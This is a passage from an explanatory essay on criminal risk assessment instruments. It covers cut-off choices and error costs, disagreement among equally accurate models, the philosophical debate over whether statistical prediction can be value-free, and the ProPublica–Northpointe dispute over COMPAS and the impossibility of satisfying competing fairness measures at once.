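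Developers can also restrict the weights for reasons other than accuracy. Singh and Castillo required that progress in rehabilitation, such as further education, could never raise a prisoner's score. A model without that restriction might fit past data slightly better, but it could raise a prisoner's score when he improved his life.

### Cheap data and common events

Developers want data that is cheap and already available, which favours arrests over convictions and short studies over long ones. They also need the target outcome to be common enough to study. In Eaglin's example, 45 of 10,000 people commit murder within eighteen months. A rule that predicted no murders would be right 99.55% of the time but useless, and 45 cases are too few to reveal much about who commits murder.

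The usual solution is to predict something more common, such as any violent offence or any arrest. This improves the statistics but changes what the score measures. A judge who wants to know whether a defendant will seriously hurt someone may get a score for the chance of any arrest, including one for shoplifting. This disadvantages people who are likely to commit only minor offences. When the ORAS team developed its pretrial tool, too few Ohio defendants had missed court or been in other trouble before trial, so the team instead added defendants from outside the state, where missed hearings were more common.

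Developers can fairly reply that a precise answer to a broad question may be more useful than a worthless answer to a narrow one. They can also narrow the question later if someone asks. For example, when judges wanted more detail from ORAS, its team produced a separate tool for misdemeanours. But without such requests, the available data largely determines what the court learns about a defendant.

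### Where high risk begins

As the Joliet example showed, the best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is. A short formula makes the connection exact. Let *p* be the probability that a person will have the target outcome, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. An agency that flags the person is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the agency does not flag the person, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

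(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

or, after rearranging,

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on either error. Suppose that an agency scores 100 people, of whom 10 have a 60% risk of a new offence, 30 have a 30% risk and 60 have a 10% risk. If the scores are calibrated, about 21 of the 100 will reoffend. The agency's view of the two errors determines whom it flags:

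| A missed case, compared with a false positive | Cut-off | People flagged | Expected false positives | Expected missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 15 |
| Four times as bad | 0.20 | 40 | 25 | 6 |
| Ten times as bad | 0.09 | 100 | 79 | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row. The top row's weighting resembles the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and an agency that applied this weighting to these predictions would flag nobody. Weighting the two errors equally produces the most correct forecasts, 81 out of 100, compared with 69 when a missed case is weighted four times as heavily. Choosing the cut-off with the most correct forecasts is also a value judgement, because it treats wrongly holding a person and failing to prevent an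 offence as equally bad.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values a cut-off implies. An agency that sets its cut-off at 10% is acting as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a false positive, even if nobody there has thought about it. The cut-off of nine points imagined earlier for Joliet separates men with a violation rate of 43.9% from men with a rate of 34.1%. That cut-off makes sense only if missing a violator is between about 1.3 and 1.9 times as bad as flagging a man who would have kept his parole.

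Greene and colleagues explain that retributivists, who believe punishment should fit what a person has already done, object to taking away someone's liberty because of a forecast. For them, no number of prevented crimes could justify the false positives. Using the formula for sentencing assumes that the two harms can be traded against each other.

The harm from a false positive depends on what the agency does after flagging someone. Kent and colleagues suggest that many false positives may be tolerable when a high score brings extra protection for a possible victim of domestic abuse, but not when it keeps a suspect in jail before trial. An agency that uses one instrument for both purposes should therefore have two cut-offs. When specialists are scarce, needless referrals can also take them away from people who need them.

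Developers make another judgment when they name the risk categories. Northpointe converts raw COMPAS scores into deciles, or tenths of a comparison group, and labels the top three "high". A person can therefore be labelled high risk because most of the group scored lower, whatever the person's chance of a new arrest. In OASys, the British probation system, "high" means that serious harm could happen at any time. In *State v. Gordon*, decided in Iowa in 2018, an instrument with three categories rated a man "high-risk" for another sexual offence, while one with five categories rated him "average risk", a label that would probably worry a judge much less.

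Kent and colleagues would prefer to give practitioners probabilities, because a cut-off can put people with nearly identical risks, such as 29% and 30%, in different categories. They acknowledge that officers may find probabilities harder to use and may invent their own cut-offs, such as treating anything above 70% as high. People can also keep using a label after staff have revised it. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that prosecutors opposed prisoners' release by quoting high RisCanvi scores that prison staff had already reviewed and lowered.

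### Durham's choice of errors

Police in Durham, in the north of England, were unusually open about which kind of error they preferred. They worked with statisticians at the University of Cambridge to build the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which advises custody officers, who decide what happens to a suspect after arrest. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers used about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012 and 34 predictors, most of them about past offending. HART is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. It forecasts whether a suspect will commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate) or none (low).

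The developers of a random forest can make one kind of error rarer by accepting more of another. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, writes that the organisation decides the cost ratios, which set how heavily each kind of error counts. Durham most wanted to avoid giving a low-risk rating to a suspect who then committed a serious offence. Its developers called such underestimates "dangerous errors" and overestimates "cautious errors", and they accepted more cautious errors to get fewer dangerous ones.

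The terms "cautious error" and "dangerous error" describe mistakes from the public's point of view. A suspect might well consider a cautious error more harmful. Durham used HART to find moderate-risk suspects for Checkpoint, a programme that offered help to stop reoffending as an alternative to prosecution. A suspect whom HART wrongly rated high risk could lose that chance unless the custody officer overruled the forecast.

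Urwin tested the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used. The test was not fully independent, because Urwin worked for the force and the statistician who helped build HART supervised the thesis. Oswald and colleagues give the overall accuracy as 62.8%, down from an estimated 68.5% when the developers built the model. Among people who went on to commit a serious offence, HART had correctly rated 52.7% as high risk, down from 72.6%.

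Urwin emphasized a different figure, the 2% rate of the worst error, in which a low forecast is followed by a serious offence. The force could therefore be "98% sure" of avoiding it. A model can achieve that rate and still miss almost half of the serious offenders, because a moderate forecast for someone who commits a serious offence does not count as the worst error. The 2% is also hard to judge without the base rate. If only a few percent of suspects commit a serious offence, a rule that rated everyone low risk would rarely make the worst error either.

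Custody officers had different preferences. When Durham asked them for their own forecasts, they avoided both extremes, chose moderate risk 61.4% of the time, and agreed with HART in 55.5% of cases. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported that HART was slightly more accurate overall than the officers in a two-year pilot.

HART also relied on the data available, which came only from Durham's own records, so an offence in another police area might not count against a suspect. The predictors included postcodes, which can stand in for wealth and social background. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* noted that the force was removing some of them. Durham stopped using HART in 2021. Kent and colleagues, relying on the campaign group Fair Trials, attribute the decision to the resources needed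 to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal standards.

### When equally good models disagree

Developers' choices matter partly because different but equally justifiable ones can give the same person different scores. Greene and colleagues call this "predictive inconsistency" and compare building an instrument to walking through a garden of forking paths. A court sees only the score at the end of one path and may not know that there were others.

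Greene and colleagues propose that developers record the reasonable alternatives for each choice and calculate a person's score under all of them. If the person stays in the same category under every alternative, the court can have more confidence in that category. If the category keeps changing, the agency may have to consider not using the instrument. They expect some disagreement to remain, because people in a diverse society can reasonably define recidivism or risk in different ways.

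Singh and Castillo studied a narrower problem, in which developers agree on the data and the outcome but can still choose among many models with similar accuracy. Using the Catalan records, they built 78 simple points-based models. All had similar error rates on the data used to build them, and similar gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. But the models differed greatly in how many points they gave to individual facts.

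They then applied all 78 models to 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. Every model made the same forecast for nearly 70% of the 1,881. Two models picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. Most disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

This is much less disagreement than some earlier research found on other data, including COMPAS records. Singh and Castillo think this may be partly because they kept only models that treated groups similarly and never penalized rehabilitation. Even so, about three people in ten would have received a different forecast from at least one of the other models. All 78 models also share the same records and definition of failure, so their agreement does not show that a different definition would have given the same result.

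When models disagree about a person's risk, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest estimate, a rule Castillo (2026) summed up as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". They base it on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and compare it to an automatic appeal for prisoners who could not realistically challenge a score themselves. They recommend it only where a high score leads to punishment or restriction. If a high score brought help, the same rule would deny help to people who needed it.

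The table compares this policy with RisCanvi as it now operates and with the average of ten single models that the researchers built before searching for smaller gaps between groups. The numbers of people are approximate and calculated from the study's error rates.

| Method | Accuracy | False positives | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 70 | 460 |
| Average single model | 64.6% | 570 | 90 |
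| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 370 | 170 |

RisCanvi and the lowest-risk policy are almost equally accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. But RisCanvi misses nearly three times as many people who return to prison, while the lowest-risk policy wrongly flags more than five times as many who do not. Compared with the average single model, the lowest-risk policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people and misses about 80 more who return to prison. That is an improvement for anyone who considers missing someone less than about two and a half times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Durham's police worried most about missing a serious offender, so they might have chosen the single model.

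The lowest-risk policy also depends on some of the choices it is meant to make less arbitrary. Adding another model to the 78 can lower a person's score but never raise it, so developers can make the policy more lenient by building more models. Its success in the test may also be partly due to the source population. The researchers left people released from 2015 to 2018 who had stayed out of prison out of the training data, because they had not yet completed five years by 2019, but kept those who had already returned. About 55% of the people in the training data had therefore returned to prison, compared with 29% in the test. Models fitted to such data will tend to overestimate risk, and choosing the lowest of 78 estimates partly corrects for that. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the imbalance and point out that any developer who wants recent data will face it, because a return to prison can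 show up within months, but it takes five years to confirm that someone has stayed out.

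## Whether any statistical model could be free of values

A defender of actuarial instruments could concede every fault described so far and still claim that a model built under ideal conditions would be free of values. The records would include every offence, the sample would leave nobody out, and the developers would have no prejudices and nothing to gain from the result. On this view, particular police forces and developers are to blame for the faults, not statistical prediction itself.

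Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this claim since the late 1940s. Under the value-free ideal, moral, social and political values should play no part in gathering evidence or accepting conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this ideal from the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that scientists can, at least in principle, keep such values out of this work. The ideal depends on the thesis, since it makes little sense to ask scientists to do something impossible. Both allow "epistemic" values, such as accuracy and simplicity, which are supposed to indicate that a theory is true.

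### Rudner's argument

The best-known attack on the thesis comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner thought the usual arguments were too weak. Scientists choose which problems to study and have human prejudices, but a defender can answer that these things happen outside the scientific method, and that a perfect scientist would keep them there. His own argument concerns a step that he thought even a perfect scientist has to take:

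1. A scientist, as a scientist, accepts or rejects hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, it would be to be wrong.
4. So a scientist, as a scientist, makes value judgments.

Rudner supported the third premise with two examples from quality control. People want to be very sure before they accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison. They accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence, because a bad buckle does little harm. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel.

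Rudner's argument applies closely to an instrument that puts people into categories. Labelling a man high risk means accepting a hypothesis about him on incomplete evidence. The evidence would be incomplete even with error-free records, because a perfectly calibrated risk of 30% does not show whether he will be among the 30 in every hundred with the predicted outcome. The cut-off formula given earlier expresses Rudner's third premise in algebra, since the right cut-off depends entirely on how serious the two possible mistakes are relative to each other.

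### Jeffrey and the percentage

An agency might avoid the problem by dropping the categories and giving the judge a percentage. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended a general version of this approach. He rejected Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and proposed that they should only assign them probabilities.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be much surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist's single verdict on the batch may suit only one of them, but if the scientist instead reports how likely it is to be safe, each can decide based on what is at stake.

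This is a good argument against labels. A judge given a figure of 30% can decide that it justifies a reminder before a court hearing but not a month in jail, while the label "high risk" sets the same threshold for both decisions. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, can make a similar argument. Its 2015 guide for practitioners describes five steps in managing a case and uses the instrument only in the first, so staff are responsible for interpreting the score and acting on it.

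Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 30%, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and that hypothesis could be wrong too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he said his position faced "great difficulties", and he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest. Another objection was that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability.

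Jeffrey's answer may work for an ideal reasoner. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel imagines a perfect Bayesian scientist, who holds a degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it by the rules of probability. Dressel argues that inductive risk does not force this scientist to make moral judgments. A computer might come closer to that ideal than a person does. It can divide 126 violators by 287 men and get 43.9% without anyone having to accept a hypothesis.

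But that figure describes men the Illinois board had already released. Anyone who tells the board that the next man's risk is 43.9% has to accept that he resembles those men closely enough, and Burgess's tables later predicted too many violations. How much checking the figure needs depends partly on what will happen to the man if it is wrong, so Rudner's third premise applies again.

An adviser also has to put results into a form that officials can use. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that science advisers therefore have to make value judgments for practical reasons, even though critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument. Singh and Castillo's proposal to use the lowest of 78 models' estimates illustrates this, because a value judgment would determine which estimate the court saw.

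### Levi and shared standards

Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, and thought Jeffrey's way out was "like crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". His 1960 reply, which *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) quotes and defends in part, challenged the third premise. Levi argued that a person can accept a hypothesis without having any practical use for it. He also argued that although a scientist needs some minimum probability for acceptance, that minimum can come from the profession's canons of inference instead of the scientist's own preferences. These canons are the shared rules that scientists commit themselves to when they join the profession. A researcher who follows the custom of treating a result as significant at the 5% level makes no fresh moral decision each time.

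Audi adds that Rudner conflated how well the evidence supports a hypothesis with whether the hypothesis is acceptable, and never showed that the standard for acceptance has to be moral. Like Levi, Audi separates accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. A researcher may accept that a drug is not toxic and still, as a responsible person, oppose its general use before further tests.

That distinction is a better defence of research on reoffending than of risk instruments. A criminologist can accept that unemployment predicts rearrest without recommending anything, but an agency commissions an instrument so that officials will act on its scores. Durham's custody officers did so when they used HART to choose people for Checkpoint.

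Levi's appeal to shared standards also has limited force because developers have no agreed standard for where high risk begins, as the conflicting ratings in *State v. Gordon* showed. Even where a custom exists, somebody chose it. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that listed the usual significance levels and conceded there was "nothing sacred" about them. Levi's reply can show that an individual developer is not imposing personal values, but the profession may have put its own values into the standard.

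### Douglas on borderline cases

Jeffrey and Levi focused on the moment when a scientist accepts a conclusion. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that scientists run the same risk of error earlier, when they choose a method, describe their data and interpret the results.

One of her cases is a study of the pollutant dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave dioxin to rats for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the slides from the female rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached different counts each time. In 1990, seven pathologists used new categories that were meant to be clearer, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote.

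A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which could lead to weak regulation and more illness. One who treats them all as cancerous will tend to exaggerate the danger, which could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve the problem, because the livers from the two higher-dose groups were visibly poisoned. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse.

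Developers of risk instruments face borderline cases too. VRAG's research assistants had to decide which acts inside an institution would have led to a criminal charge outside. Suppose that, among 1,000 people with the same score, 150 clearly commit a violent offence and another 50 get into scuffles that a coder could classify either way. The group's risk is 20% if the scuffles count as violent offences and 15% if they don't. A judge who receives only one of these figures can't tell that someone made this choice, let alone correct for it.

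This is a serious problem for Jeffrey's division of labour, because value judgments affect the probability before the judge sees it. A developer could report both figures and let the judge choose, but ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the instrument, too many for any judge to compare.

Douglas argues that the consequences of error help settle how much evidence to demand, but that a value judgment is never evidence that something is true. A coder may classify an ambiguous scuffle as violent because missing real violence would be worse than a false positive, but may not classify a plainly harmless incident that way.

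### Longino and Johnson on simplicity

A developer also needs a way to make predictions about new people from old records. Burgess's twenty-one factors, each worth one point or none, allow 2,097,152 combinations, and he had records for 1,000 men from each prison. Many new prisoners would have had a combination that no earlier man shared. Estimating such a man's risk from the records required an assumption about which differences mattered, and Burgess assumed that only the total score mattered. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion.

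The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five values that help scientists choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Defenders of the value-free ideal usually treat these as epistemic. In the 1990s Helen Longino argued that they can carry political content, and compared them with an alternative list from feminist work in science. That list includes novelty, which competes with consistency with accepted theories, and "ontological heterogeneity", the willingness to recognize different kinds of things, which competes with simplicity. If accepted theories ignore women, a scientist who insists on consistency with them will probably ignore women too.

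In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson extends this argument to machine learning. She sets aside biased data and self-interested engineers, and argues that even a "superhuman engineer" could not build a value-free algorithm. She finds two separate arguments for this conclusion in Longino's work.

The *justification argument* is about the reasons for choosing a standard. An engineer who picks the simpler of two models has to explain why simplicity should matter in this case. Johnson expects the explanation to involve what the program is for and where people will use it, which are partly social and political matters. If so, the preference for simplicity also rests on social and political values.

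The *constitutive argument* is about what a standard amounts to in a particular society. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that American regulators approved in 1992 at the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between the sexes, and twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should. Some still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson argues that the trial researchers' preference for a simple theory led them to treat the male body as the standard. They could have done this without any sexist motive, because their society already treated men as the standard.

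### One model for men and women

COMPAS provides a test of both arguments. The legal scholar Melissa Hamilton's 2019 study, mentioned earlier, found that COMPAS overestimated women's risk. Johnson cites a similar result from the news organisation ProPublica, which found that women were 19.4% more likely than men to get a higher score after controlling for the same factors, although women commit fewer crimes overall.

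A preference for simplicity could produce this kind of error even with perfect data. Suppose that 1,000 people have the same age and record, and that 40% of the men and 20% of the women will commit a new offence. The simplest model leaves out sex and assigns everybody the average risk. A slightly more complex model includes sex and assigns men a risk of 40% and women 20%.

One common measure of accuracy is the average squared error. It counts a new offence as 1 and no offence as 0, takes the difference between each forecast and what happened, squares it and averages the results. The table shows how much including sex would improve the model by this measure.

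| Women among the 1,000 people | Risk given to everyone by the simple model | Overestimate of women's risk | Reduction in squared error from including sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 10 points | 4.8% |
| 200 | 36% | 16 points | 2.8% |
| 50 | 39% | 19 points | 0.8% |

The fewer women there are, the more the simple model overestimates their risk, and the less correcting it improves overall accuracy. A developer who adds a factor only when it reduces the error by at least 1% would leave sex out of the model in the last row, where the overestimate for women is largest. Women get the least protection from this rule when they are a small minority, even though it counts everyone's error equally and does not refer to women.

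This supports part of the constitutive argument, because the effect of preferring simplicity depends on who is in the sample. It does not show that simplicity is itself a political value. Anyone can find the mistake without a feminist theory of science by comparing the women's scores with their later offences. Hamilton's finding also can't show whether a preference for simplicity caused the error in COMPAS, since errors in estimating women's risk can have other causes.

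The justification argument depends on the developer's reasons for leaving out sex. They may be practical or legal, for example that judges will find one scale easier to use or that a court might object to two. The concern that 50 women are too few for a reliable estimate is epistemic, and the developer can check it. With 10 new offences among 50 women, a standard 95% confidence interval for their risk runs from about 11% to 33%. The simple model's estimate of 39% is above that whole range, so the small sample would be a weak reason to leave out sex.

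### Sterkenburg's reply

The most careful reply to Johnson is *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025) by the philosopher Sterkenburg, who accepts much of her conclusion. He grants that values affect which problems engineers take on, which data they use, and whether they accept and deploy a finished model. He focuses on the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a model, because studying it helps bring out engineers' epistemic reasons, but he does not claim that this or any other stage is free of values. He also grants that the algorithm can't be neutral between all possible worlds. The "no-free-lunch" theorems show that any learning algorithm will perform badly in some possible situations, so every algorithm relies on assumptions that the data alone do not justify.

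He thinks Johnson moves too quickly from the need for assumptions to the presence of values, because an assumption may simply be a belief about the subject. A chemist who thinks that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can draw a conclusion about a salt from a few samples, and the reason is factual. When Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a neural network to read handwritten zip codes in 1989, they built in the assumption that a feature detector that helps in one part of an image will probably help in other parts too. They had learned this from studying shape recognition. Similarly, a developer who assumes that people offend less as they grow older is relying on evidence about crime.

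Sterkenburg also defends the general rules of learning. One of the most basic is to pick the candidate model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Theorists have proved that if the set of candidates is limited enough and the sample large enough, the chosen model will probably be almost as accurate on new cases as the best model in the set. An engineer can therefore justify restricting the candidates to fairly simple models on grounds of accuracy. Johnson's argument requires that the politics of a particular application can undermine this justification, but Sterkenburg doubts that they can, because theorists developed it without any specific application in mind.

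Another disagreement is about where justification ends. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that any justification for assuming the future will resemble the past is circular. Johnson suggests that people have to stop giving reasons at some point, and that deciding to stop is a practical choice that depends on values. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume's sceptic is right, moral and political values cannot supply the missing justification either, so a lack of epistemic reasons does not show that values have taken their place.

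Yet he holds that engineers can't put these epistemic reasons into practice without making other kinds of choices. The theorem about accuracy assumes that all cases come independently from one unchanging source, which theorists assume partly because it makes the mathematics easier. The assumption is doubtful for parole, since laws and policing change. LeCun's team trained its network using squared error because the training method needed a smoother measure than a count of mistakes. The choice was reasonable but "epistemically unforced", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Wendy Parker.

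Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience of this kind belongs with ethical and social values. He also doubts that anyone can fully separate the learning algorithm from the rest of the work, because choosing a measure of error is part of both defining the problem and solving it. He does not assess the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest.

His position fits the example of men and women better than Johnson's does. The complaint that the simple model is wrong about women is weaker if accuracy is merely a political value. But the example also shows why a choice left to the developer can matter morally. If the developer counts correct forecasts, treating anyone above 50% as a future offender, both models predict that nobody will offend and are right equally often, so including sex doesn't improve accuracy. Including sex always improves accuracy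 if the developer measures it by squared error. Both measures are respectable, and the choice between them can determine whether women get scores that are far too high.

### Words that describe and judge

Some philosophers find values in the language of science as well as its methods. Hilary Putnam argued that "thick" terms describe and evaluate at once, so a science that uses them can't fully separate facts from values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "dangerous" as an example, since calling a technology dangerous describes what it might do and implies that this would be bad. John Dupré holds that scientists can often replace such terms with neutral ones but lose something, because the terms reflect why people care about the subject. In his view, many scientific statements, such as that electrons have a negative charge, are value-free only because nothing practical depends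 on them.

Anna Alexandrova makes a related argument about the sciences of well-being. As Magnus (2018) summarizes it, researchers who make claims about matters such as health necessarily rely on judgments about what is good for people, and are right to do so. Magnus points out that arguments like hers and Putnam's apply to some sciences but not others.

The vocabulary of criminal risk assessment carries value judgments. People speak of the risk of an arrest but the chance of a job, because "risk" implies that the event is unwelcome. "Recidivist" suggests someone who has relapsed into crime, yet under many instruments it would include a man whom police arrested by mistake. "Dangerous" can make a likely shoplifter sound like a likely murderer. In each case, an official who hears only the word may think worse of a person than the recorded facts justify.

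A developer can remove much of the value judgment from a risk label by writing "30% of people with this score were arrested within two years" instead. This wording keeps nearly everything a court needs and makes clear that the event is an arrest. Value-laden wording is therefore a stronger argument against an instrument's labels than against its arithmetic. Neutral wording does not explain the developer's choice to predict arrests, which involves values however it is described.

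### How much of the argument survives

Some parts of statistical work can be free of moral and political values. Once people have agreed on what counts as an arrest, which group to study and for how long, the percentage of the group that police arrested is a matter of fact. A prosecutor and a prison abolitionist should get the same figure, and none of these arguments gives a good reason to doubt it.

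An agency needs more than that figure because it wants a forecast about someone new and expects officials to act on it. Developers have to classify ambiguous cases and choose a measure of accuracy, and someone has to judge when the forecast is reliable enough to use. Evidence can rule out many of the options. Stamenkovic (2023), who wants to revive the legacy of the value-free ideal, argues only that scientists should minimize the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, not that they can exclude it. Developers can work toward this by, for example, collecting more data on women or checking whether a different measure of accuracy would change anyone's score.

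When the remaining options all give a person the same score, the choice between them does not affect that person. This may be common, since the 78 Catalan models all agreed about most of the people in the test. For the rest, the forecast depended on which model the developers used, and even an impartial developer would have had to decide which kind of mistake to risk.

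## Why "unbiased" depends on the measure of bias

An instrument's mistakes can also affect one group more than another, and agencies that call an instrument unbiased usually mean that its mistakes do not. But there is more than one way to count mistakes, and in 2016 a news organisation and the maker of COMPAS drew opposite conclusions from much the same figures.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica report, examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, where courts used them in setting bail. It opened with two people arrested for petty theft. An eighteen-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 out of 10 (high risk). A 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools, and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 (low risk). Two years later, she had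 no new charges, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Any imperfect instrument will produce some pairs like this, so the charge of bias depends on the statistics.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 pretrial cases. They searched county records for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in about 4% of a sample of cases. For their main comparison, they meant to keep only people they could follow for two years. They ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings, and treated any score of 5 or more as a forecast of reoffending.

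| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score of 4 or less, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score of 4 or less, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

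ProPublica based its case on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among people with a new arrest, it gave low scores to white defendants much more often than to Black ones.

According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), Northpointe tested for predictive parity, which requires flagged people in each group to be equally likely to reoffend. Another group of critics, including Lowenkamp, the co-author of the PCRA study, tested calibration instead and found that a given score meant about the same risk of a new arrest for both races.

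ProPublica's figures roughly support both replies. The support is weaker for low scores, because 35% of Black defendants with low scores were arrested again, compared with 29% of white defendants with low scores. If arrests measured crime accurately, that gap would mean COMPAS was slightly lenient towards Black defendants.

Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, since Northpointe calls scores from 5 to 7 "medium". But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap was smaller in percentage points than with the lower cut-off, but the ratio was larger.

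*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a more serious fault. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years if they had no new arrest, but wrongly kept them if they had one. This raised the overall rate of new arrests in the data from about 36% to 45% and inflated the figures that Northpointe relied on. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people without a new arrest and the second only among people with one.

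ProPublica's regression is weaker evidence. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later conduct. But the regression grouped ages into only three bands, although age was the strongest predictor. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old counted as the same age, so if Black defendants were younger within a band, the apparent effect of race could have been an effect of age.

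Northpointe had an obvious interest in defending its product. Its test covers only the people COMPAS has flagged, so it can't show how likely someone who won't reoffend is to be flagged, which matters to defendants. Chouldechova found that the racial gap in false positives remained among people with few earlier offences and among people charged with misdemeanours. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

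### Why both could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were dividing the same mistakes by different totals. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged are 45% of the 1,795 who had no new arrest, but 37% of the 2,174 whom it flagged. Chouldechova showed how the two fractions are connected:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the target outcome. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the instrument flags. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the instrument does not flag.

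The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the instrument correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the formula.

Suppose an instrument has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in the other:

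| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag means a 60% risk in both groups, as Northpointe would want, yet a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Because the first group has more correct flags, it also has more wrong ones, and it has fewer harmless people to receive them. This happens even if the developer has no prejudice and the records are perfect.

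Making the false positive rates equal would create a different inequality. Raising the second group's rate to 40% would mean flagging 280 of its harmless members instead of 120. Flagged people in that group would then have a 39% risk, compared with 60% in the other group, so a judge who treated all flagged people alike would be too harsh on the second group.

Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County to the white level, while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups, would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the reliability of the flags differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group. But two defendants with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which many people would regard as a clearer case of bias than the one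 ProPublica reported.

Leaving unequal error rates uncorrected also does harm. If a judge gave every flagged person an extra year in custody, Chouldechova's method, applied to ProPublica's error rates, implies that among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 78 days more on average than white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They showed that no scoring method can meet three conditions at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are: scores are calibrated within each group, people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

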